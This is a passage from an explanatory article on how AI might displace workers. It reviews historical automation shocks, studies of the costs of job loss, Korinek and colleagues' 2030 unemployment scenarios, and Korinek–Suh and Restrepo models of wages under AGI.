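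The recovery among younger women also depended on where they lived. In cities hit hard by the Depression or dominated by manufacturing, other employers made up for less of the loss.

### Robots and Chinese imports

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial robots, which are programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble without an operator. US firms installed about one new robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each region's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots spread and how fast those industries adopted robots in Europe. They used this prediction instead of actual robot numbers because local troubles might lead firms to buy robots, which could make a simple comparison between regions misleading. They also found that the exposed regions had not already been diverging from other regions between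 1970 and 1990.

Each robot eliminated about six jobs in its own region, including some in shops and on building sites, because local people had less to spend. Other regions gained a little from cheaper goods. Allowing for those gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a national loss of about 3.3 jobs per robot. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. With about 120 million US workers in the early 1990s, that amounts to about 400,000 jobs lost over 14 years. The national figures rely on a model of trade between regions and are less certain than the local ones.

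*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots did not reduce total employment in Germany, because new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing. German firms tended to keep their existing workers and give them new tasks, so the burden fell on young people looking for a first job, whereas at AT&T it had fallen on the women already working there. Who bears the burden therefore depends largely on whether employers lay people off or stop hiring. Warnings about AI and entry-level jobs describe something closer to the German pattern, but without the new service jobs.

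Chinese imports are a better test of a sudden shock than robots, which arrived slowly. A worker whose factory closes loses the same job whether a machine or a foreign competitor takes over the work. China's exports surged in the 1990s and even more after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 US regions by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. It used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate China's growing strength from changes in American demand. It attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition. Most of the people who lost work in the exposed regions left the labour force, so the unemployment rate reflected only a minority of the losses.

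*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. Imports levelled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed regions were still depressed in 2019. Few people moved to places with more work, although standard economic theory predicted that they would.

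*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers and found a partial recovery, much like the telephone case. The number of jobs in the exposed regions more than recovered after 2010, though employment still lagged behind population. The new jobs, in fields such as health care, education and retail, rarely went to former factory workers. They went mainly to immigrants, women, graduates and people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived.

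National unemployment nevertheless averaged 4.6 percent in 2007. A shock that eliminated about 2 million jobs and lasted a decade could ruin particular towns while barely affecting the national rate.

### What losing a job costs

Several studies have followed individual workers after layoffs, whether or not automation was the cause. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used payroll records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to study people who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left while it was shedding a large part of its workforce. Firms that cut deeply let go of good workers too, so this design reduces the risk of comparing weak performers with strong ones. About six years later, the displaced workers still earned 25 percent less than similar workers who had kept their jobs. Even those who found work at similar firms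 had large losses.

Workers lose more earnings when they are laid off in a weak economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used nationwide Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to project 20 years of losses for men who had been with a larger employer for at least three years before a mass layoff. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. The mechanization of farms in the Depression and of telephone exchanges in depressed cities fits the same pattern, so AI layoffs during a slump would probably do lasting harm to more people than the same number of layoffs in a boom.

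Some displaced workers also die earlier. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the Pennsylvania payroll records with death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after a mass layoff was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. A yearly risk of death of 3 in 1,000, for example, would rise to between 4.5 and 6 in 1,000. The effect shrank quickly, but 20 years later the rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher than expected. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier. Men who lost more income had larger increases in mortality.

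These are averages for long-serving workers, who have the most to lose, and Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was in a deep industrial slump. A 24-year-old who loses a first office job would normally lose much less. But most of the workers in these studies could look for similar work at another firm, whereas an accountant might not be able to if AI had reduced the demand for accountants everywhere.

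### Whether the record applies to AI

Economists who expect the record to hold have a good argument that automation takes time. Inventors had built mechanical telephone switches by the 1880s, but AT&T only began to adopt them in the late 1910s, and the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s, according to the Chicago Booth article. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) blamed much of the delay on the fact that operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did, so AT&T had to reorganize before the machines were useful. AI is also physically limited by the supply of computing power. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take vastly more computing power than firms now use. The extra demand would raise its price, and people would keep the tasks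 they could do for less.

The delay will probably be shorter for AI than it was for the telephone, though. Dial service required new equipment in every exchange and a new telephone in every home, whereas AI reaches office workers through computers they already have. The limit on computing power is more serious, but it matters less each time developers find a way to do the same work with less computing.

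The breadth of AI's possible effects is harder for optimists to address. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AI is a set of tools that affect jobs differently, and that few individual uses of it would affect as many people as abruptly as the dial telephone did. This is a fair point about any one occupation, but Amodei's forecast is about many occupations at once, and no earlier case combined the scale of farm mechanization with the speed of the change to dial telephones.

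| | Period | Change | Percentage points of the workforce per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US farm work | 1900–1970 | From 41% to 4% of workers | 0.5 |
| Industrial robots | 1993–2007 | About 400,000 jobs lost | 0.02 |
| Chinese imports | 1999–2011 | Up to 2.4 million jobs lost | 0.15 |
| Amodei's forecast | Five years at most | Unemployment from about 4% to 10–20% | 1.2–3.2 or more |

The rows measure slightly different things. The farm figure includes everyone who left farming for another job or never entered it, while Amodei's figure counts only people left looking for work. His forecast therefore implies that even more people would be displaced. Nobody can say from experience how an economy would cope with displacement at that rate, and pessimists can't cite a historical case in which one failed to cope.

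The remaining disagreement is over new tasks. Optimists can point to many distinguished people who failed to foresee them. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Lichtenberg reports that Citadel thinks Keynes underestimated how much people would want to buy. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief said he did not see how new industries could "employ everybody who wants a job", but US employment has grown by tens of millions since then.

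Leontief also compared workers to horses, which sums up the pessimists' case. After railways arrived, people still needed horses to pull ploughs and carts. Tractors and trucks later took over that work, leaving nothing that horses could do more cheaply. Tractors and telephone switches could do too few tasks to displace people in the same way, but Korinek warns that AI might also learn the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take. The record of earlier automation is therefore a better guide to jobs that depend on physical skill or a person's presence than to office work.

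Hand-loom weaving is one partial precedent for workers moving into a new trade that is then automated too. Spinners who took up the hand loom in the 1780s had about 30 years of good or tolerable pay before power looms began to spread. Leicht fears that AI could shorten that interval to less than the time it takes to retrain.

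## How displacement becomes unemployment: a model of the years to 2030

No economy has gone through displacement as broad and as fast as Amodei forecasts, so estimating its effects requires a model. Korinek and colleagues built one that runs to the start of 2030, which the research institute of Amodei's company, the Anthropic Institute, published in September 2026. An AI company has an interest in how people see AI's effects on work, but the paper sets out every equation, and economists including Acemoglu and Restrepo commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. The paper presents three scenarios and assigns no probabilities to them.

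Displacement leads to unemployment in the model because pay falls slowly when demand for workers drops, and because people who change occupation have trouble getting hired.

### From AI's share of the work to fewer office jobs

The model divides workers by whether AI affects their work before 2030. The affected group is everyone in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. This group includes teachers and registered nurses, much of whose work AI cannot do. The model treats all other workers, such as builders, cooks and drivers, as unaffected.

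Five numbers describe AI in each scenario. Capability (m) is the share of all paid work that AI can affect, and diffusion (d) is the share of that work for which people use it. The other three are the productivity gain on each task done with AI (a, in natural logarithms), the share of AI use that automates the task rather than helping a person do it (s), and the number of new tasks for people per automated task (n).

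| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (m × d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share automated (s) | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (n) | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

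In the extreme scenario, 0.5 times 0.6 gives 0.30, so AI takes part in 30 of every 100 units of paid work, or about half of all cognitive work. It automates 27 of the 30 and helps people with the other 3. Those 3 also need fewer people, because each person gets more done. Cheaper work attracts some extra demand, but Korinek and colleagues assume that a 10 percent fall in a task's price raises the amount bought by only about 5 percent. The 3 units therefore shrink to 2. With no new tasks, people lose 28 units in all. The general formula is:

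human work lost = m × d × [1 − n × s − (1 − s) × e^(−a/2)]

For the extreme scenario this is 0.30 × [1 − 0 − 0.1 × 0.67], or 0.28.

The workforce then has 72 units of work left to share. About 38 are outside the cognitive occupations, as before, and 34 are inside. If people could move freely and everyone earned the same wage, cognitive jobs would fall by 23 percent, from 62 to 48 percent of employment. Korinek and colleagues call this allocation the target. Nobody is unemployed because of AI at the target, and the unemployment in their scenarios comes from the difficulty of reaching it.

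### Why the displaced do not simply move

Employers who need fewer office workers could keep them all if pay fell far enough. In the model, pay closes only half the gap to that level each year, measured in logarithms, and until it gets there employers want fewer workers than they have. If office workers earn $40 an hour and employers would keep everyone at $24, pay is about $31 after one year and $27 after two.

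They begin by not replacing people who leave. About 0.63 percent of cognitive workers quit each month in normal times, or roughly 7 percent a year, and employers lay off only the surplus that remains:

layoffs = surplus workers − quits

In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years, slowly enough that employers can reduce staff by hiring less, without laying anyone off. This would hurt the people they would otherwise have hired, as happened with robots in Germany.

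Workers without a cognitive job can look in both groups of occupations, but a software engineer does not become an electrician overnight. The model reduces the weight of their search outside their own group:

effective search for other jobs = jobless from other occupations + μ × jobless from cognitive occupations

In normal times μ is 0.17, so 100 jobless office workers looking for manual work lead to as many hires as 17 jobless manual workers would. The substantial scenario lowers μ to 0.08 and the extreme one to 0.04. Employers outside the cognitive occupations also need time to create and advertise jobs. Each month they post openings for a tenth of the extra workers they want in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and half in the extreme one. The faster posting in the extreme scenario holds down unemployment there.

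Of every 100 people in the labour force in mid-2026, about 60 have a cognitive job. In the extreme scenario, roughly 13 of those jobs are gone by the start of 2030. Other occupations have gained about 5 workers, and 8 more people are unemployed. Those other occupations now employ about 41 of every 100 people, but would employ about 50 if workers could move freely between occupations.

Unlike in the Great Depression, when jobs were scarce almost everywhere, mass unemployment in this model coexists with a severe shortage of workers outside the office. Employers there pay a third more than they would without AI, but former office workers cannot get these jobs. The Rajans expected displaced office workers to drag down the pay of gardeners and waiters. In the model, their pay rises instead, because output grows by a third and demand for physical work increases faster than workers move into it.

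### The three scenarios

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
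| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario is the most informative for anyone worried about social collapse, because it shows how a technology can transform office work and shift a lot of income to owners of capital while unemployment stays at an ordinary level. The economy grows faster than the United States did in the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Yet unemployment reaches only 4.6 percent, the same as the average for 2007.

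Only the extreme scenario passes 10 percent unemployment, reaching 11.9 percent. That is near the bottom of the 10 to 20 percent range Amodei gave Axios in 2025, so most of his range requires assumptions harsher than this scenario's, or some force that the model lacks. The simulation stops at the start of 2030, so it cannot show whether unemployment would stay that high for years. Total pay in this scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and practically all the extra output goes to owners of capital. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could compensate cognitive workers for their losses.

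The three scenarios start from the same point and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so low unemployment in late 2026 is compatible with all of them. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two would show how quickly capability, use and productivity gains were rising.

### What it takes to reach 12 percent

The formula for lost human work makes it possible to change one assumption of the extreme scenario at a time.

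| Extreme scenario with | Human work lost | Fall in cognitive jobs if people could move freely |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 28% | 23% |
| People using AI for 20% of what it can do, instead of 60% | 9% | 6% |
| One new task for every two automated, instead of none | 14% | 10% |
| Half of AI use automating, instead of 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Demand three times as responsive to price | 26% | 21% |

Adoption matters most. The share of all work done with AI has to rise about 21-fold, from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030. The starting values are based on data, though the data are imperfect. The 14 percent for capability comes from Anthropic's records of the work people do with its AI model, Claude, and is conservative because assistive use counts only half. The 10 percent for diffusion draws on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. Korinek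 and colleagues lowered that figure because firms that use AI apply it to only a few tasks.

The 2030 values are assumptions. A capability of 50 percent is near the high end of the feasibility estimates in OpenAI's study of GPT-4, and it no longer looks far-fetched given what AI agents can now do. Diffusion of 60 percent is harder to believe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expects the technology to improve very fast but spread more slowly than most people assume. She also cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by just 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent. That figure counts firms rather than tasks, so firms that already pay for AI could still give it much more of their work.

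The assumption that no new tasks will appear has the weakest support. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates imply about one new task for every two automated, even in the decades after 1987, when the creation of new tasks fell behind automation. Assuming none amounts to accepting Korinek's argument that AI will learn the new jobs as well. The model shows what would follow from that argument but doesn't test it.

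The automation share has better support. Anthropic found that people hand over the whole task in about half of Claude chat conversations and in about three quarters of use through other companies' software. As agents account for more of this use, 90 percent is a plausible extrapolation.

Evidence on how often workers change occupation comes from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. Among jobless cognitive workers who found a job, 19 percent found it outside the cognitive occupations, while 11 percent of job-finders from other occupations moved into cognitive ones. These two figures give the normal μ of 0.17. Managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office workers, and μ for them alone would be about 0.09, so the substantial scenario's 0.08 has some basis. The extreme scenario's 0.04 is a guess. Korinek and colleagues reason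 that switching gets harder when a large part of a group tries it at once. This is sensible, but no one has observed the effect at this scale.

### Slower pay cuts and scarcer capital

Economists have no agreed estimate of how slowly pay adjusts. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which suggests that 90 percent of the gap could remain after a year, but the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity. Korinek and colleagues assumed that 50 percent remains, arguing that pay adjusts faster when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They also reran the extreme scenario with other values.

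| Share of the pay gap left after a year | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

With the same AI, then, unemployment could be 3 percent or 15 percent, depending on how quickly pay adjusts. If it adjusts at once, almost all office workers keep a job, but their wages fall by 42 percent. That would be a catastrophe for tens of millions of households with mortgages, even though the unemployment rate would be typical of an unusually healthy economy. But slow pay adjustment cannot produce mass unemployment by itself. In the substantial scenario, even the slowest adjustment raises total unemployment only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

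The other rerun changes how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. In the main scenarios, each 1 percent rise in the return on capital brings in 3 percent more capital. If it brings in only 1 percent more, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher. GDP is still 21 percent higher, but more of the gain goes to owners of the scarce capital. If investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, the average wage is 30 percent higher.

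The main setting seems too generous for so short a period. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it allows more capital growth than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that a world market finances computing equipment and that builders can install it in a year or two. But the capital stock in the extreme scenario ends up 56 percent larger than without AI. Since the model's economy normally holds capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, the extra would cost about two years of GDP. Building that much by 2030 would be extraordinary, even with foreign money.

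Scarcer capital would mean a smaller boom and lower pay, but it would not reduce the number of people who need to change occupation, because the formula for lost human work does not include the supply of capital. One of the paper's variants combines scarce capital, the substantial scenario's AI, and the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and changing occupation. In this variant, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Workers could therefore lose a good deal even if AI is much less powerful than in the extreme scenario.

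### What US adults expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults to estimate the model's inputs. About a quarter said AI could already build and maintain a working software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to run a small online business profitably with no employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, and 40 percent said it never would. The median respondent thought people would use AI for 40 percent of what it could do, and that a displaced worker would take about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

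Korinek and colleagues then ran the model on each person's answers. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the model, reports that about 10 percent of respondents were in line with the extreme scenario.

These results are weak evidence about the future and only moderate evidence about public opinion. The survey did not ask anyone to forecast unemployment. Korinek and colleagues also took the values for new tasks, wage rigidity and capital supply from the substantial scenario, which accounts for part of the results' agreement with it. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions about 2030, partly because the survey asked some respondents about 2027 instead.

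The answers also depended on the wording. When the survey listed eight tasks, from writing emails to winning a Nobel prize, the median cognitive worker's choices implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group gave a median answer of 27 percent. The lower figure would mean that AI could do about 17 percent of all work, less than even the modest scenario assumes.

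### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out several things that could make unemployment worse. In it, layoffs do not reduce sales at other firms, and no bank fails because laid-off workers stop paying their mortgages. Nolan points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics. In every scenario, former office workers turn to physical work, and far fewer jobs would be open to them if machines could also wire houses and stock shelves.

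Other omissions have the opposite effect, raising the model's estimate of unemployment. Governments in the model do not respond to rising unemployment, whereas real ones might subsidize hiring or pay for retraining. The model also ignores political opposition to data centres, which could slow AI down, and the extra spending and jobs that come from building them.

Anthropic reports that reviewers of the draft disagreed about the scenarios. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme case was "better read as a thought experiment". Others thought the modest case already understated what the data show, or that AI might speed up technological progress much more than the model allows. In the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. The model includes the gains from AI that improves AI only through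 its assumed capability and productivity figures.

Ben Moll, one of the reviewers, and the economist Alex Imas have since argued against double-digit growth in the next decade. Nolan lists five things that Moll says would all have to go right. AI would need to spread far faster than any earlier technology and to start improving itself. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, demand would have to absorb all the new output, and the world would have to avoid a major cyber incident that wrecked trust and investment. If Moll is right, the boom in the extreme scenario is unlikely. The layoffs could still happen without it, since firms can automate work even when doing so saves them little, but the fast-growing demand for builders and cooks depends on the boom.

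The model also understates how much displaced workers lose. In the model, a former accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, whereas long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning much less years later. The model also assumes that AI never causes people to leave the labour force. After the surge in Chinese imports, most of the people who lost work in the exposed regions stopped looking for it.

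### Tireless applicants and retraining queues

Other search models include different obstacles. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 human job seekers at 25 firms. Wages are fixed, and AI costs 70 percent of a human wage. Adding AI raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, but the increase depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. It is 7.2 points when demand responds weakly and close to zero when demand responds strongly, because growing firms then have openings for people too. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, stronger demand saves few jobs because machines handle the extra orders for automated tasks.

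The simulation deserves very little weight as a forecast. It begins with 200 positions for 300 people, so a third of them would be out of work even without AI, and Fofanah writes that the results put "no numbers on real markets". Its most interesting result is that unemployment rises more, by 9.2 points, when AI costs as much as a person. Firms then expand less and dismiss no one, but AI applicants still win many of the openings. The result barely changes if each AI system sends out one application per period instead of five. AI applicants still have other advantages: they apply in every period without tiring, do not hold out for a minimum wage, and are not wrongly rejected by screening software.

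Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, fills a more serious gap by letting people leave the labour force. AI eventually takes over 35 percent of all work in this model, and only the speed varies. Displaced workers queue for retraining and new jobs, and the system can handle only so many of them:

completions per year = Z × [1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z)]

Here U is the number of people in the queue and Z is the most people the system can handle in a year. When the queue is short, a worker takes about nine and a half months on average to get through it. As the queue grows, the number of people who get through each year approaches Z, and everyone waits longer. Some people give up and move to disability benefit or early retirement.

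In the main comparison, Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 percent if it takes 4.4 years. Just under a third of the workforce is displaced in both cases, so about 2.5 percent of all workers leave for good on the slower path and about 8 percent on the faster one. Each layoff also lengthens the wait for other displaced workers. At the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs the others waiting a total equivalent to 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the worker's own loss.

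Levy Yeyati matched the 8 percent to a 2024 survey of displaced US workers, but nobody has measured the capacity of the whole system, and the results are sensitive to it. With half the capacity, 24 percent leave the labour force on the slow path and 45 percent on the fast one. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. People who leave the labour force are not counted as unemployed, so rapid automation could end the working lives of millions of Americans while official unemployment stayed well below 10 percent.

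## Wages and jobs if AI can do all human work

In the 2030 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, displaced workers can still move into other occupations, however long that takes. AGI would remove that option, because machines could do those jobs too. Economists have two leading models of this case. Both assume that pay adjusts until everyone who wants work has it, so they can predict wages but not mass unemployment.

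### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into elementary tasks, far smaller than reviewing a contract, and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures takes almost none, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal. In their model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that threshold keeps rising.

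Dividing work this finely weakens the usual hope that new tasks will replace old ones. Writing instructions for AI systems was a new job, but it combined old elements, such as deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging whether to try again. Once machines can do all the elements, they can also do any new job that combines them.

Production requires every task, and more of one is a poor substitute for too little of another, so whoever does the scarce tasks earns well. Human work stays scarce as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task:

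capital ÷ share of tasks machines can do > labour ÷ share of tasks only people can do

In one of the paper's examples, the economy has ten machines for every worker, and each machine is as productive as a person at automated tasks. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example, with output and the wage both starting at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | 0% | 50% | 82% | 87% | 91% or more |
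|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 11 |
| Wage | 1 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Labour share | 100% | 100% | 84% | 43% | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Once machines can do more than about 82 percent of tasks, so many people crowd into the remaining ones that their work is no longer scarce. The wage then falls by about 85 percent, reaching its lowest point when machines still can't do 9 percent of tasks. From then on, an extra worker adds exactly as much to output as an extra machine.

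Investment can delay the fall in wages. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, human work would stay scarce until machines could do 99 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to the pace of automation. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some will always remain for people, and wages can rise forever as long as investment keeps up. But the brain has finite computing power, which suggests that there is a limit. Once machines reach it, they can do all human work, so building more of them no longer makes that work more valuable. Wages then fall to what a machine earns, however much people save.

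Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for automation, starting from an economy in which workers receive 66 percent of income. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at roughly the pace of the past century. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that period ends. If this takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases, wages end up almost two thirds lower than at the start, while the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. On the fourth path, where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages also collapse but start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

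These simulations hold general technology constant and assume that natural resources never run short. If AI also automates research, better technology raises the value of everything, including an hour of human work, and wages can grow again even after a collapse. Limited resources make workers worse off. When a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, accounts for 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even on the slow path, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two changes, so their paper doesn't show which effect would be larger.

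Society could also reserve some jobs for people after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. If there were enough of them, human work would stay scarce and wages would keep growing. In the 20-year simulation, a government that wants the highest possible wage growth starts holding back automation in about year 14. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all the output it could have had. The policy might also be hard to sustain, because a defendant who knew that AI judges were less biased might object to a human one. Priests and judges are also a tiny part of the workforce.

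### A wage equal to the computing it saves

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from computing power instead. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, which here includes the energy machines need for physical jobs. He assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo discloses in the paper that he has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

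In the model, work is either a bottleneck or supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in the amount or value of that work. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both the amount and value of that work stay within limits. Restrepo suggests hospitality, literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

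All bottleneck work is eventually automated, meaning that AI does at least part of each kind. If some kinds were left entirely to people, the amount of that human work would stay fixed while the rest grew with compute, and the human work would hold back the whole economy. The value of that work would rise until it was worth using compute to do it, whatever the finite cost.

Let c be the compute needed to replace an hour of human work on a task. Then

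work done = human hours + compute used ÷ c

and multiplying both sides by c gives

c × work done = compute used + c × human hours

An hour of human work is therefore interchangeable with c units of compute. When a person takes over an hour of the task, those units become free for other uses, so the economy in effect has a single pool of compute to which people add a little. Restrepo assumes that doubling the pool doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck and c is the same for everyone, this means

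output = A × (compute + c × human hours)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, extra machines made each worker more productive. In this formula compute and labour simply add up, so extra compute does nothing for the value of an hour's work.

Suppose a unit of compute produces $2 of output and replacing an hour of human work takes 20 units. Each hour a person works then frees compute that produces $40 of output elsewhere, and competition among employers sets the hourly wage at $40. The table shows an economy with 100 such workers.

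| Compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Total pay per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $8,000 | $40 | $4,000 | 50% |
| 18,000 | $40,000 | $40 | $4,000 | 10% |
| 198,000 | $400,000 | $40 | $4,000 | 1% |

The labour share falls toward zero while the wage stays at $40. Better software also leaves the wage at $40 if it halves the compute required for every task, because each unit of compute then produces twice as much. But if it halves the compute required for only one worker's task, her wage falls to about $20, unless she can do other work that is harder to replace.

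Wages for supplementary work also have a ceiling. If the compute needed to replace an hour of a potter's work costs $10, the potter must earn less than $10 an hour, because firms would automate the pottery at a higher wage. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work not to be automated, but the paper raises this only as a possibility. People would keep such work because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

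The limit may be far off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. By those estimates, computers would need at least 80,000 times their present capacity to match the brains of everyone alive. The comparison is crude because a job may need much more or much less compute than a brain uses.

### Smooth and abrupt transitions

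Pay could reach this limit gradually or in jumps, depending on what is scarce before then. If compute is scarce, many jobs that AI can do are still too expensive to automate. As compute grows, firms automate the tasks that need the least of it, and workers move to their remaining tasks. Pay in an occupation may fall for a while, but it never jumps, and total pay rises throughout.

If compute is plentiful and know-how is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as AI learns it. People whose work AI cannot yet do earn a large premium, because their work limits how much the rest of the economy can produce. When AI learns the last of their tasks, the premium disappears at once. A surgeon might earn $400 an hour before that point and $40 after it. This abrupt path is much more dangerous for a society than a gradual one, since whole occupations would lose most of their income together while still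 owing mortgages based on their old pay.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their reply to Restrepo, *Discussion*, expect a lack of compute to delay the automation of some tasks and a lack of know-how to delay others. They also object that Restrepo's model takes the growth of compute for granted. Yearly improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. One study they cite found that people would remain cheaper for many computer vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Expensive compute would delay Restrepo's limit but also make the smooth path more likely.

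### Whether workers as a group could lose

Restrepo concludes that the average wage ends up higher than it was before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they earned before. A competitive economy employs people where they add most to output, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least that much.

Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation at all, but today's workers already benefit from a great deal of it. The difference matters in Korinek and Suh's example, where the wage ends at 1, the same as before any automation. This satisfies Restrepo's result, but the wage had been 6.8 in between, and workers would compare their pay with what they earned last year.

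The argument also fails if production needs something scarce besides compute and labour. People in the AI-free zone would need land, energy and minerals, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this, but answers that AI would help expand the supply, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. People who own little could still be worse off, because the gains could go to the owners of those resources. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, quote Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth.

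The model assumes that employers always pay workers what their work is worth. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to stop doing so. Their other main objection is that some work cannot be separated from the person who does it. For example, few people would pay to watch machines play football. They concede that this would not stop AI from driving growth, but it could leave people a protected source of income.

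### What comparative advantage guarantees

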